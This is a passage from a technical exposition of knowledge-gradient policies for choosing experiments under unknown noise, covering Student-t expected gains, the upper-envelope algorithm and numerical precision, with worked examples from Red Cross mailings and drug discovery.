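The combined design leads before the test, and the preparedness story alone leads after it. The leader changes because the slopes differ. If the slopes were equal, every estimate would change by the same amount, and the combined design would still lead whatever the result.

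This would happen if the charity tested the plain letter first. With x = (1, 0, 0), all four slopes are 0.21, because every design contains the baseline and the plain letter contains nothing else. The test would reduce uncertainty about the success rate of every design, but its knowledge-gradient factor is exactly zero.

After the combined design has failed, the plain letter is worth testing. Because of the negative covariances, its slopes are now 0.17 for the plain letter, 0.11 for the card or the story alone and 0.06 for the combination. If the plain letter also does badly, the charity can attribute more of the earlier failure to a low baseline and less to the card and the story. A marketer would call this a control group. The covariance matrix accounts for when one would help, although the formulas don't mention control groups.

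A single precision ρ for all alternatives also simplifies comparisons. The difference between the true values of two designs is a linear combination of the coefficients, so under the normal-gamma belief, after centering and scaling, it has exactly a Student-t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom. When each alternative has its own unknown variance, the difference involves two independent Student-t variables and, as Branke and colleagues point out, is only approximately Student-t.

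This model assumes that every measurement is equally noisy. That assumption fails if some campaigns go to 1,000 donors and others to 10,000, because chance alone makes the variance ten times larger in the small ones. One remedy is to replace the 1 in 1 + x'Σx with a known number that depends on the measurement, leaving only the overall noise level unknown. *Sequential Learning in Designing Marketing Campaigns for Market Entry*, by Moazeni, Defourny and Wilczak, does something similar for insurance advertising. There, the effects of the features vary at random from one campaign to the next, so some combinations of features are noisier than others. The four updates keep their form, and the prediction is still a Student-t with 2a degrees of freedom.

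### What the experimenter learns about the noise

The current values of a and b affect the factor through the slopes and the degrees of freedom. The updated values, a' and b', do not enter it directly, because the final choice is the alternative with the highest w'θ', which contains neither of them. Learning about the noise therefore has no value of its own under one-step reasoning. It becomes useful only at later measurements, when the new a and b change the slopes.

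This omission matters less than one might expect. In terms of the standardized surprise, the update of b is

b' = b(1 + T²/(2a)).

The distribution of T does not depend on the measured alternative x, and neither do the distributions of a' and b'. Every alternative is therefore expected to reveal the same amount about the noise, so a policy can ignore this kind of learning when choosing what to measure and still expect to learn as much about the noise. Consistent with this, error in the estimated precision fell at about the same rate in Han's simulations under every policy that learned the noise.

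The ratio b/a, which sets the size of the slopes, changes by a factor of (2a + T²)/(2a + 1). It rises when the surprise T is greater than 1 or less than −1, and falls when T is between −1 and 1. In the Red Cross case T was exactly −1, so b/a stayed at 0.09.

If the surprise had been three units, b/a would have risen by a factor of 2.6. The variance of each coefficient, which is Σᵢᵢ · b/(a − 1) when a is above 1, would have risen from 0.18 to 0.29 even though Σ shrank. A measurement can increase a coefficient's variance only when the noise is unknown, because a very surprising result then suggests that all measurements, including past ones, were less reliable than the experimenter thought.

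### When the degrees of freedom are few

Each measurement adds one degree of freedom. As a grows with b/a held fixed, the belief about the noise variance narrows around b/a, and T approaches a standard normal variable. In this limit, the formulas reduce to those for known noise, with λ = b/a.

The difference can be large at the start of a campaign. A standardized surprise of more than 3 in either direction has a probability of 0.3 percent under the normal distribution but 4 percent under the Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. After 20 measurements the charity would have 24 degrees of freedom, and the probability would be 0.6 percent. The heavier tails matter most for alternatives well behind the leader. If an alternative is the only one with a nonzero slope and trails the leader by three times that slope, its knowledge-gradient factor is 0.0004 times the slope under the normal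 distribution and 0.025 times the slope with 4 degrees of freedom, more than sixty times as much. An experimenter who treats b/a as the true variance will therefore dismiss some of these alternatives too early.

If T has 2 or fewer degrees of freedom (2a ≤ 2), its variance is infinite. The knowledge-gradient factor still exists as long as 2a is above 1, but a method that needs the variance will fail, which is why the tables Han and colleagues provide for approximating T begin at 3 degrees of freedom. If 2a is 1 or less, T has no mean. The expected gain is then infinite for any measurement that produces unequal slopes, so the policy cannot rank these measurements. Starting with a above 1/2 avoids this problem. An experimenter who starts with a at 1/2 can instead choose the first measurement by another rule, after which 2a equals 2.

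### Setting the prior

Old data offer the most natural starting point. Suppose the charity has n past campaigns, with their features in the rows of a matrix X, and fits r coefficients by least squares. It can then set

θ = the fitted coefficients, Σ = (X'X)⁻¹, a = (n − r)/2, b = half the sum of squared residuals.

With these values, b/a is the usual estimate of the noise variance, and the predictive distribution is the standard one for a new observation, with n − r degrees of freedom. Han describes the posterior means as the sequence of least-squares estimates, which is true when the prior itself comes from a least-squares fit, as it does here. With any other proper prior, the posterior means combine the data with the prior mean.

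Ryzhov, Han and Bradić (2016), in *Cultivating Disaster Donors Using Data Analytics*, analyzed 8.6 million Red Cross mailings from 2009 to 2011. They found that appeals about preparedness worked better than those about cleaning up after disasters, and that supporter cards helped while address labels did not. In their simulation, a design strategy built on these findings raised the success rate from 5.4 to 8.1 percent. Han takes the starting θ and Σ for the experiments from this analysis. A prior from so much data can be too confident, though, if donors have changed since 2011. The data also contain nothing about features the charity has never tried, so someone has to choose a variance for each by judgment. It must not be zero, because a coefficient with zero variance in Σ will never change, whatever the results.

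Setting the prior by judgment also requires care, because Σ is relative to the noise variance. Suppose the Red Cross decides that its mailings are noisier than it thought and raises b from 0.18 to 0.72, changing nothing else. This quadruples the noise variance, but it also quadruples the variance of every coefficient. The slope of the combined design then doubles from 0.45 to 0.90, although more noise should lower it. To change only the noise, the charity must also divide Σ by four, which gives a slope of 0.34. The normal-gamma belief always ties the coefficient variances to the noise variance, so it can't represent the opinion that the noise might be of any size but the card effect is surely small.

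For a given list of measurements and results, θ' does not depend on a or b, so a wrong belief about the noise can't distort the estimates directly. But it can lead the experimenter to measure the wrong alternatives. If b/a is a ninth of the true noise variance and Σ is correct, all slopes are a third of their proper size, and alternatives worth measuring again seem to have little chance of proving best. The error lasts longer when a is larger. Suppose the true noise variance is 0.09 and the prior puts it at 0.01. After 20 measurements, b/a will typically have reached about 0.077 if a started at 2, but only 0.023 if a started at 50.

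A wrong θ combined with a small Σ does more damage. The estimates barely respond to the data, so the surprises stay large and the updates add them to b. The experimenter then attributes to noisy measurements errors that come from the prior. An interaction missing from the model has a similar effect. The larger b gives some protection that a fixed λ would not, because it widens the uncertainty when the model fits badly, but the four updates cannot distinguish surprises caused by chance from those caused by a bad model.

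Han's simulations use three priors for the noise, and two of them are hard to reconcile with real mailings. With a = 10 and b = 1, the typical noise standard deviation √(b/a) is 0.32, so a change of one standard deviation turns a success rate of 5.4 percent into 4.0 or 7.3 percent. With a = 1 and b = 10, the standard deviation is 3.2, and the same change gives 0.2 or 57 percent. The third prior, a = 0.5 and b = 1, starts at exactly one degree of freedom, where the expected gain is infinite, although Han's theory assumes more than one. Under that prior, about 11 percent of simulated problems have a noise standard deviation above 10. Han always draws the true precision and coefficients from the prior that the policies start with, so the experiments test the policies only when their prior is correct.

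## Computing the expected gain exactly

Before a measurement, the experimenter can list two numbers for every alternative i: its present estimate p_i and its slope q_i. The updated estimate will be p_i + q_iT, where the standardized surprise T has a Student-t distribution with s = 2a degrees of freedom. The knowledge-gradient factor is then a function of the two lists,

h(p, q) = E[max over i of (p_i + q_iT)] − max over i of p_i.

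The slopes q depend on which alternative the experimenter is considering, while the estimates p stay the same, so choosing the next measurement takes one evaluation of h for each alternative. Since T is a single number, the experimenter can compute h exactly with a sort, some division and a short formula.

Take three alternatives with two features each, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 1). The mean of the coefficients is θ = (1.0, 0.8), so the estimates are 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and −0.2 for C. Let Σ be the identity matrix and a = b = 2, so b/a = 1 and T has 4 degrees of freedom. The true value of C is B's true value minus A's.

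For a measurement of C, the slope formula gives −0.577 for A, 0.577 for B and 1.155 for C. A surprisingly good result for C suggests that the second coefficient is higher than expected or the first is lower, so it raises the estimate of B and lowers the estimate of A.

### The upper envelope

Each alternative's updated estimate, plotted against T, is a straight line whose height at T = 0 is the present estimate. Once T is known, the best choice is the alternative whose line is highest at that T. The line segments that are highest at each T form a chain called the upper envelope.

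In the example, A is highest on the far left because its line is the only one that slopes downward. A and B cross at T = 0.173, where both estimates are 0.9, and B and C cross at T = 1.732, where both are 1.8. Under the predictive distribution, the observation of C is y = −0.2 + 1.732T, so these breakpoints correspond to observations of 0.1 and 2.8. The experimenter keeps A if the observation is below 0.1, switches to B if it is between 0.1 and 2.8, and switches to C if it is above 2.8. These cases have probabilities of 56, 36 and 8 percent.

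Because T has mean zero, the average height of the current leader's line equals the leader's current estimate. The factor is therefore the average vertical gap between the envelope and that line. The gap is zero where the leader's line is highest and grows steadily beyond each breakpoint.

### Finding the breakpoints

With three lines, one can read the breakpoints off a sketch. For thousands of lines, Frazier and colleagues give a method that goes through the lines once, in order of slope. They wrote it for normal beliefs, but the lines don't depend on the distribution of T, so Han could reuse it for the Student-t case. It has four steps:

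1. Sort the lines by slope, from lowest to highest.
2. If several lines have the same slope, keep only the one with the highest estimate.
3. Take the remaining lines in order and build a list of those on the envelope. For each new line, find where it crosses the last line on the list. If that point is at or to the left of the point where the last line took over from the line before it, delete the last line and try again with the one before. Otherwise, add the new line to the end.
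4. Read off the breakpoints, which are the crossings between neighbors on the finished list.

Two neighboring lines cross where p_i + q_iT equals p_{i+1} + q_{i+1}T, which gives

c_i = (p_i − p_{i+1}) / (q_{i+1} − q_i).

Without step 2, equal slopes would cause a division by zero. When the charity in the Red Cross case tests the combined letter, the card-only and story-only letters both have a slope of 0.30. Their lines are parallel, so the card-only letter, which has the lower estimate, can never lead after that test.

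Step 3 removes alternatives that are never the best, but for a less obvious reason. If we add a fourth alternative, D = (0.3, 0.3), to the small example, its estimate is 0.54, and measuring C gives it a slope of zero, between those of A and B. D overtakes A at T = 0.797, but B has already overtaken D at T = −0.450, so D is never the best. The method therefore deletes D and compares B with A directly, which gives the correct breakpoint of 0.173. If D were not deleted, the factor of C would be 0.349 instead of 0.529.

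A beats D only for small T and B beats D only for large T, but at every T at least one of them beats D. Powell and Ryzhov draw a similar picture but describe the losing alternative as dominated by every other alternative for any value of the surprise, which can't be quite right because straight lines with different slopes always cross.

Deleting a line means only that its alternative cannot be the final choice after this one measurement. The alternative may still be worth measuring, and its line may return to the envelope when the experimenter considers measuring a different alternative, because the slopes change.

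The method works because each new line is steeper than all the lines before it. It is the highest line once T is large enough, so it always belongs on the list. It crosses the old envelope once, from below to above as T increases, so it can remove lines only from the right-hand end of the list. Once one line passes the test, all the lines before it also stay. Frazier and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that after each step the list describes the exact envelope of the lines processed so far.

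### One term for each breakpoint

To average the gap, start at T = 0, where the present leader is on top, and move right along the envelope. At each breakpoint c_i the envelope becomes steeper by q_{i+1} − q_i. This adds

(q_{i+1} − q_i) × max(T − c_i, 0)

to the gap. Moving left from zero, each breakpoint adds a similar term, with T − c_i replaced by c_i − T. The Student-t distribution is symmetric around zero, so a breakpoint at −2 contributes as much on average as one at 2 with the same change in slope. Define

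f_s(c) = E[max(T − c, 0)],

the average amount by which T exceeds c, counting zero when it doesn't. Then

h(p, q) = sum over the breakpoints of (q_{i+1} − q_i) · f_s(|c_i|).

Every term is positive because T can exceed any number. The factor is therefore zero only when all the slopes are equal, which leaves no breakpoints. In the earlier medical example, the gain could also be zero in other cases, because a trial could only succeed or fail.

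Powell and Ryzhov define h without subtracting the current maximum, but the sum they give for h is the gain, which already has that maximum subtracted. The slip doesn't affect which alternative has the largest factor, but someone who programs the formula and subtracts the maximum again will get the wrong gain.

### The Student-t formula

It remains to find f_s. Let g_s be the density of T and G_s its cumulative distribution function. By definition,

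f_s(c) = ∫ (t − c) g_s(t) dt = ∫ t g_s(t) dt − c(1 − G_s(c)),

with both integrals running from c to infinity. The density is a constant times (1 + t²/s)^(−(s+1)/2). Multiplying it by s + t² raises the exponent by one, and differentiating the product gives

d/dt [(s + t²) g_s(t)] = −(s − 1) t g_s(t).

So t g_s(t) is the derivative of −(s + t²) g_s(t)/(s − 1). For large t, the product (s + t²) g_s(t) behaves like t^(−(s−1)), which goes to zero when s is above 1. Only the value at c is left, and

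f_s(c) = ((s + c²)/(s − 1)) · g_s(c) − c(1 − G_s(c)).

For s at or below 1 the integral diverges, hence the infinite expected gains under such priors.

As s grows, (s + c²)/(s − 1) approaches 1, g_s approaches the normal density φ, and G_s approaches Φ. The limit is φ(c) − c(1 − Φ(c)), which is the function f(−c) from the formula for independent normal beliefs. The extra multiplier in the Student-t formula comes from the integral of t g_s(t). For a normal density, the same integral is φ(c), with no multiplier.

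In a long campaign the estimates and slopes also change as s grows, and Han and colleagues prove that the whole factor still converges to its normal counterpart. The convergence of T to a normal variable doesn't guarantee this, because very rare but enormous values might still contribute to the average. They rule this out by comparing the later distributions with the initial one. The tails get thinner as s rises, so beyond some fixed point every later density lies below the initial one. If the initial s is above 1, the initial tail's contribution to the average shrinks to zero further out, and the later tails contribute even less.

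With 4 degrees of freedom, the formula reduces to ordinary arithmetic:

f₄(c) = (c² + 2) / (2√(c² + 4)) − c/2.

At c = 0 this gives 0.5, compared with 0.399 for the normal version.

The same function appears in an older rule called LL1, where LL stands for "linear loss". LL1 applies when the alternatives share no coefficients and each has its own unknown noise variance. The experimenter compares each alternative only with its best rival, so there is one breakpoint and one term. (The 2018 draft of Powell and Ryzhov's book multiplies this term by the reciprocal of the scale. It should multiply by the scale itself, or the result is not in the units of the alternatives' values.)

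### The three alternatives worked through

For a measurement of C, the slope rises by 1.1547 at the breakpoint 0.1732 and by 0.5774 at the breakpoint 1.7321. The factor is

1.1547 × 0.4190 + 0.5774 × 0.0789 = 0.4838 + 0.0455 = 0.529.

If the experimenter measures A instead, the slopes are −0.7071 for C, 0 for B and 0.7071 for A. All three lines are on the envelope, with breakpoints at −1.4142 and −0.2828, and the factor is

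0.7071 × (0.1094 + 0.3735) = 0.341.

If the experimenter measures B, A has a slope of 0, while B and C both have a slope of 0.7071. C drops out because its estimate is lower than B's. The one remaining breakpoint is at 0.2828, and the factor is 0.7071 × 0.3735 = 0.264.

The last column of the table gives the factors for an experimenter who treats b/a = 1 as the exact noise variance and uses the normal formula.

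| Measured alternative | Present estimate | Breakpoints | Factor with Student-t | Factor with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1.414, −0.283 | 0.341 | 0.218 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.283 | 0.264 | 0.193 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.173, 1.732 | 0.529 | 0.377 |

The policy selects C, although C has by far the worst estimate and a greedy experimenter would measure A. The main question before the final choice is whether A or B is better, and C's value is exactly the difference between them. Measuring C changes the estimated difference with a slope of 1.155, compared with 0.707 for measuring A. The chance that C turns out best contributes only 0.0455, or about 9 percent of C's factor. If the experimenter could measure C but not make it the final choice, its factor would be 0.484, while A and B would tie at 0.264.

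A simpler formula skips the envelope, compares the measured alternative with its best rival and treats the rival's estimate as fixed. In this example it gives 0.264 for A, 0.264 for B and 0.189 for C, so it ranks C last even though C is the best measurement. Updating all three estimates correctly afterwards does not prevent this error. Powell and Ryzhov tested this shortcut in simulation. Every run used the correlations to update beliefs, but only some used them to choose measurements. They report considerable value in using the correlations for both.

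Another shortcut is to compare each rival with the current leader separately and add up the expected gains. Powell and Ryzhov describe this sum as an upper bound used in deriving the linear-loss methods. It is too high because it counts both gains when B and C both overtake A, even though the experimenter can choose only one of them. For a measurement of C, it gives 0.90 instead of 0.529.

In the Red Cross example, when the charity tests the combined letter, the envelope consists of the plain, story-only and combined letters. Its breakpoints are at −1.33 and −0.67, and the slope rises by 0.15 at each. The knowledge-gradient factor is therefore 0.15 × (0.119 + 0.246) = 0.055 logits, or roughly a third of a percentage point in the success rate. The factor is 0.047 for testing the card alone and 0.025 for testing the story alone. The card's is larger because its estimated effect is closer to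 zero, so one result is more likely to change the estimate's sign.

### Heavy tails and long shots

The Student-t factors in the table are all 37 to 56 percent higher than the normal ones. The gap widens quickly as a breakpoint moves away from zero. The next table gives the value of one breakpoint per unit of slope change.

| Distance of the breakpoint from zero | 4 degrees of freedom | 24 degrees of freedom | Normal |
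|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.412 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.0013 | 0.00038 |
| 5 | 0.0069 | 0.0000083 | 0.00000005 |

For large c, f_s(c) falls in proportion to c^(−(s−1)). With 4 degrees of freedom it is close to 1/c³, so doubling a large distance divides the value by about eight. The normal version behaves like φ(c)/c², which falls faster than any exponential. Doubling the distance from 5 to 10 divides the normal version by about 7 × 10¹⁶.

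With 4 degrees of freedom, T exceeds 3 about fifteen times as often as a normal variable does. When it does, it exceeds 3 by 1.27 on average, compared with 0.28 for a normal variable. Both differences increase the expected gain from an unlikely improvement.

This can change which alternative the experimenter measures. Suppose the leader is known to be worth 10, a close rival has an estimate of 9.9 and a slope of 0.1, and a long shot has an estimate of 7 and a slope of 1. Measuring the rival or the long shot changes only its own estimate. Under the normal formula, the close rival has a factor of 0.0083 and the long shot 0.0004, so the experimenter measures the close rival. With 4 degrees of freedom, the factors are 0.017 and 0.025, so the experimenter measures the long shot. With 24 degrees of freedom and the same estimates and slopes, they are 0.0094 and 0.0013, so the experimenter measures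 the close rival again. An experimenter who is still unsure about the noise should therefore be more willing to measure long shots than one who has measured the noise well.

Using the normal formula with a larger variance would not give the same effect, because any fixed variance that is right at small distances is too small at large ones. The expected noise variance under the belief is b/(a − 1), which is 2 in the example, and T also has variance 2. With that variance, the normal formula gives factors of 0.390 for A, 0.307 for B and 0.600 for C, which are all too high. At a distance of 3, it gives 0.0086 per unit of slope change, a third of the correct value.

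The extra value of long shots also depends on the normal-gamma belief's assumption that the coefficient variances are proportional to the noise variance. Under this assumption, a very large surprise is as much evidence that the coefficients are far from their estimates as that the measurements are noisy, so the estimates move in proportion to the surprise, however large it is. If the coefficient variances were fixed, the experimenter would attribute most of a very large surprise to noise, and long shots would be worth less than the formula gives.

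Han compared the Student-t policy in simulations with the normal version, which treats the initial a/b as the true noise precision throughout. Each problem had ten features (nine that the charity could control directly and one interaction), 512 possible designs and 20 measurements, and Han ran 100 problems for each prior. The Student-t policy had a significantly lower opportunity cost with a = 1 and b = 10, and also with a = 0.5 and b = 1. The two policies performed about equally well with a = 10 and b = 1, which gives 20 initial degrees of freedom.

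That pattern fits the theory, since the two formulas differ most when there are few degrees of freedom. But the normal version also never corrected its initial noise estimate, so if that estimate was badly wrong, all its slopes were the wrong size for the whole campaign. The experiment shows that learning the noise helps when the noise is poorly known, but not how much of the benefit comes from the heavier tails and how much from correcting b/a.

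### Avoiding rounding error

Summing over the breakpoints can be more accurate than computing E[max] and then subtracting the current maximum. If the estimates are near a million and the gain is a billionth, the subtraction loses most of the accuracy. The sum avoids this because it computes the gain directly and adds only positive terms.

The function f_s still contains a subtraction. A computer that stores about 16 digits rounds Φ(10) to exactly 1, so a program that computes 1 − Φ(10) gets zero and reports f(−10) as φ(10), about a hundred times the correct value. Because the distribution is symmetric, the program can avoid this error by computing the upper tail directly as Φ(−c) or G_s(−c).

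Another problem is that the normal density rounds to zero in double-precision arithmetic about 39 units from the mean. Breakpoints can be that far out late in a campaign. For example, if the leader is ahead by 1 and the slopes have shrunk to 0.025, the breakpoint is at 40. When all the factors round to zero, the alternatives appear tied, and the program may repeatedly select whichever is first in the list. This is unlikely with 4 degrees of freedom, since f₄(40) is about 0.000016, but the risk grows as the degrees of freedom increase.

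Working with logarithms avoids this. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the alternative with the largest log factor also has the largest factor. For each breakpoint, compute

ℓ_i = log(q_{i+1} − q_i) + log f_s(|c_i|),

and let L be the largest of these numbers. Then

log h(p, q) = L + log(sum over the breakpoints of exp(ℓ_i − L)).

The largest exponential in the sum is exactly 1, so the sum can't round to zero. Any term that does round to zero is too small to matter.

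The program must not compute f_s first and take its logarithm afterward, because by then the number may already be zero. Taking the density out as a common factor gives

log f_s(c) = log g_s(c) + log[(s + c²)/(s − 1) − c(1 − G_s(c))/g_s(c)].

The program can compute log g_s(c) from the formula for the density without ever computing the density itself. It can find the ratio (1 − G_s(c))/g_s(c) by subtracting the log density from the log of the upper tail and taking the exponential. In the Student-t case the bracket remains accurate, because for large c its two parts are in the ratio s to s − 1 and don't cancel completely. In the normal case the bracket becomes 1 − c(1 − Φ(c))/φ(c), which is close to 1/c² for large c. There the program should switch to the approximation

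log f(−c) ≈ −c²/2 − ½ log(2π) − 2 log c.

Rounding can also make two equal slopes differ by 10⁻¹⁷, which creates a false breakpoint whose term is at most 10⁻¹⁷ times f_s(0). This is harmless on the ordinary scale, but on the logarithmic scale, where the program may be comparing factors of 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰, a false term of that size could decide the next measurement. To avoid this, a program can treat slopes as equal if they differ by no more than the expected rounding error. Powell directs readers who would rather not write the code themselves to an open-source library by Frazier.

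### The cost of one decision

For one candidate measurement, sorting M slopes takes on the order of M log M operations. The pass through the sorted lines takes less computation because each line joins the list once and leaves it at most once, even though a new line can delete many old ones. Frazier and colleagues use this to show that no statement in the procedure runs more than 2(M − 1) times. Evaluating f_s at the breakpoints takes at most M − 1 steps.

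The slopes change with the measured alternative, so the experimenter has to repeat the sort for each of the M alternatives. This takes on the order of M² log M operations per decision, not counting the computation of the M² slopes. With r features, each slope takes up to r multiplications. In the drug problem most features of a compound are zero, so each slope takes few multiplications and sorting takes most of the time.

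For Han's 512 designs, M² log M is about 2.4 million (with logarithms to base 2), which is trivial for a computer. For 100,000 compounds it is about 170 billion. A computer that performs a billion such operations per second would take just under three minutes, which is easily acceptable for a chemist who waits a day for each test. But each additional feature that the experimenter can freely include or leave out doubles the number of alternatives and slightly more than quadruples the work. Ten more features would increase the time from three minutes to nearly nine years, so larger problems need a method that doesn't go through every pair of alternatives.

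## Computing the policy over very many alternatives

Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million designs, and thirty give about a billion, which is too many to consider every pair. A linear model makes a full covariance table unnecessary. If the experimenter can combine the features freely, it also reduces the number of line segments in each envelope. Finding the best measurement without going through every design requires an approximation.

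### Beliefs about coefficients instead of alternatives

Under a linear model with known noise, the experimenter stores only θ and C, the mean and covariance matrix of the coefficients, and works out anything about the alternatives when it is needed. To find the slopes for a measurement of x, the experimenter first computes

u = Cx / √(λ + x'Cx),

which lists how far each coefficient's estimate moves per unit of standardized surprise. The slope of any alternative z is then z'u. For a compound with one substituent at each of five sites, that is a sum of six numbers, one for the baseline and five for the substituents. The slopes are exactly those that a full covariance table would give, as long as the covariances in the table come from the linear model.

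Negoescu, Frazier and Powell needed this saving in their 2011 drug-discovery study. Their largest problem had 87,120 compounds, so a full table would have had 7.6 billion entries. They put the memory needed at 14 GB, which is about enough to store half of the symmetric table at four bytes per entry. Their linear model had 43 coefficients, so C had only 1,849 entries and took up a few kilobytes.

The time per decision is still a problem, because a program that stores only C must sort 87,120 lines for each of the 87,120 compounds it might measure.

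### One small calculation per site

Negoescu and colleagues avoid the long sorts by using the way a chemist would pick the best compound. Suppose the molecule has several sites, each compound has exactly one option at each site (which may be "nothing attached"), and every combination is allowed. Write θ₀ for the estimated baseline and θ_ij for the estimated contribution of option j at site i. The compound with the highest estimate then has the best option at each site:

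max over z of z'θ = θ₀ + sum over sites i of (max over j of θ_ij).

The same holds after the next measurement, with each θ_ij replaced by θ_ij + u_ij Z. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even though the same random number Z moves the estimates at every site. The baseline's average doesn't change, so it cancels, and

KG(x) = sum over sites i of (E[max over j of (θ_ij + u_ij Z)] − max over j of θ_ij).

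Each term is the function h from the envelope method, applied to the options at one site. With five sites and ten substituents at each, the program computes five envelopes of ten lines instead of one envelope of 100,000 lines, and the result is still exact.

The sum also shows that a site makes a compound more worth testing only if the result could change which option looks best at that site. If one substituent looks far better than the others at site 1, that site adds almost nothing to any compound's factor, and the chemist should choose a compound for what testing it could reveal about the other sites.

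The calculation can be even simpler at the start of a campaign if the coefficients have no covariances and all options at a site have equal variances. Then λ + x'Cx is the same for every compound, and a test changes only the estimates for the baseline and the compound's five substituents. This means the chemist can pick the most informative substituent at each site separately, doing 50 small calculations instead of computing 100,000 factors. The shortcut works only for the first test, because its result creates covariances between sites.

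For later decisions, the program still computes a factor for every compound. In the five-site example, each factor takes about 300 additions to find u and fewer than 200 steps to sort the five short lists, so all 100,000 compounds take roughly 50 million operations, compared with 170 billion before. Ten more yes-or-no features would raise the time for one decision to about two minutes, compared with almost nine years for the standard method on the same computer.

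### The 2011 drug-discovery study

Negoescu and colleagues took their test problem from the chemical literature. It consists of a base molecule with five sites and a list of substituents that could go at them. They fitted the linear model to published measurements and used the fit as the prior. For each simulated campaign, they drew a set of true coefficients from this prior, then used each policy to choose compounds and observed their values with noise.

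On the full set of 87,120 compounds, the knowledge-gradient policy took less than three seconds per decision, which is negligible next to a test that takes a day or more. It was about 100 times faster than a version that stored beliefs on the coefficients but still sorted all the compounds. The calculation also gives a knowledge-gradient factor for every compound, so a chemist can rank the compounds by this factor and skip those that are toxic, insoluble or hard to make.

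The knowledge-gradient policy was compared with random measurement and with one-factor-at-a-time testing, in which the chemist tries one substituent per test and cycles through the list. The comparison used noise standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, one below and one above the level in the real data.

| Number of compounds | Noise standard deviation | Simulated campaigns | Competing policies |
|---|---|---|---|
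| 2,640 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 100 at each noise level | Random, one factor at a time |
| 87,120 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 10 at each noise level | Random, one factor at a time |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 75 | Random |

In all four comparisons with both competitors, the knowledge-gradient policy had the lowest average opportunity cost over most of the campaign. Its advantage was large at around 20 tests, and it found a nearly optimal compound within about 30. Thirty tests are too few to estimate 43 coefficients by least squares. The policy can work with so few because the prior already contains information and the chemist only needs to know which option is best at each site.

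In the 75 campaigns with 10,000 compounds, the policy was well ahead of random measurement on average during the first 20 tests, but random measurement did better in a fair number of individual campaigns. After 20 tests, the policy was almost always ahead. A chemist who can run only ten tests could therefore still do worse with the policy than with random measurement.

The evidence for the largest problem is weaker than for the others because it comes from only ten campaigns per noise level. All the campaigns also favored the policy, because the true values came from the policy's own prior and were exactly additive. Neither competing policy uses earlier results to choose the next compound. The study is therefore good evidence for letting results guide the tests, but it doesn't show that the knowledge-gradient policy does this better than the greedy rule or Thompson sampling would.

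### Compounds that depart from the sum of their parts

Real substituents interact, so Negoescu and colleagues also describe a model that allows deviations from additivity. Each compound's true value becomes

x'β + δ_x,

where δ_x is a deviation that belongs to compound x alone. The deviations are independent and normal with mean zero and variance v.

A test of one compound gives no information about another compound's deviation, so the program has to store only the deviations of compounds that the chemist has already tested. It can treat the rest of the 87,120 deviations as unchanged from the prior. After tests of 100 different compounds, the covariance matrix has 143 rows and columns, so it is still much smaller than the table that the linear model avoided.

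A larger v makes the policy rely less on the shared coefficients. Suppose the linear part of compound x has variance 1, its covariance with compound z is 0.6, and the noise variance is 0.25. Without deviations, a test of x moves the estimate of x with a slope of 0.89 and the estimate of z with a slope of 0.54. With v = 1, the slope for x rises to 1.33 and the slope for z falls to 0.40. The deviation of x acts as additional noise when estimating z, and repeating the test of x does not average it away.

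The drawback is that the factor no longer splits exactly by site. The chemist may have already tested the compound with the best option at every site and found it worse than the sum of its parts. Optimizing each site separately would then give the wrong final choice.

### Yes-or-no features with unknown noise

The proof of the split requires only that the standardized surprise have mean zero, so it also works when the noise is unknown and the Student-t variable T replaces Z. Han and colleagues prove this version for binary features, each of which is either in the design or out of it.

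The best design then includes every feature whose estimated coefficient is positive and leaves out the rest. Feature j contributes max(θ_j, 0) to the highest estimate now, and max(θ_j + u_j T, 0) after the measurement, where

u = Σx · √(b / (a(1 + x'Σx))).

Their proof divides the range of T at −θ_j/u_j, the point at which the estimated coefficient changes sign. In terms of the function f_s from the exact Student-t calculation, the result is

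KG(x) = sum over features j with u_j ≠ 0 of |u_j| · f_s(|θ_j| / |u_j|).

The baseline is not in the sum because every design includes it.

In the Red Cross example, the charity tests the letter with both the card and the preparedness story. The estimated effects are 0.1 for the card and 0.2 for the story, and each has a slope of 0.15. The card contributes 0.15 × f₄(0.67) = 0.037 and the story contributes 0.15 × f₄(1.33) = 0.018. The total is 0.055 logits, the same value obtained from the envelope of all four letters. The two breakpoints on that envelope are the test results at which the card and the story stop being worth including.

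The split fails if the charity can't choose the features separately. This happens when the budget allows at most three gift items, because adding one may mean dropping another. It also happens when features interact, for example when a card works well only with the preparedness story. In 2013, Han and colleagues limited the easy calculation to models without two-way interactions.

A few isolated interactions add little computation, though. If the card and the story interact only with each other, the charity can treat the pair as one site with four options: neither, card, story, or both. In a problem with nine controllable features and one interaction between two of them, the factor becomes the sum of seven two-line calculations and one four-line calculation, whereas the full envelope would have 512 lines. But if interactions link all the features, they form a single group that contains every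 design.

### Replacing the Student-t with a few points

With thirty yes-or-no features, each factor is a sum of at most thirty terms, but there are still a billion designs to score. The sum is not a concave function of x, so a hill-climbing search can stop at a design that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Han and colleagues turn the problem into one that optimization software can solve. Their first step, called quantization, replaces the Student-t distribution with a small number of weighted points.

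Each of the J points t_j stands for the range of T closer to it than to any other point, and its weight w_j is the probability that T falls in that range. The best set of points minimizes the average squared distance from T to the nearest point, which makes each point the mean of T within its range. Han and colleagues publish the best sets of five and ten points for 3 to 20 degrees of freedom and for the normal distribution. The table gives some of their five-point sets and the weights calculated from them.

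| Degrees of freedom | Points | Weight of 0 | Weight of each inner point | Weight of each outer point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, ±1.5520, ±5.6124 | 0.506 | 0.229 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0, ±1.1977, ±3.4130 | 0.418 | 0.250 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0, ±0.8820, ±2.1008 | 0.331 | 0.251 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 0, ±0.8176, ±1.8882 | 0.313 | 0.248 | 0.096 |
| Normal | 0, ±0.7646, ±1.7241 | 0.298 | 0.244 | 0.107 |

With few degrees of freedom, the outer points lie far out and have little weight, which reflects the heavy tails.

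The expected highest estimate after measuring x is now a sum of J terms:

sum over j of w_j · max over z of z'(θ + t_j u).

Each term contains its own maximization, over the design that the charity would finally choose if the surprise were t_j. Since the weights are positive, the program can do all these maximizations at once. It looks for the next design x and, together with it, J provisional final choices x¹, …, x^J that maximize

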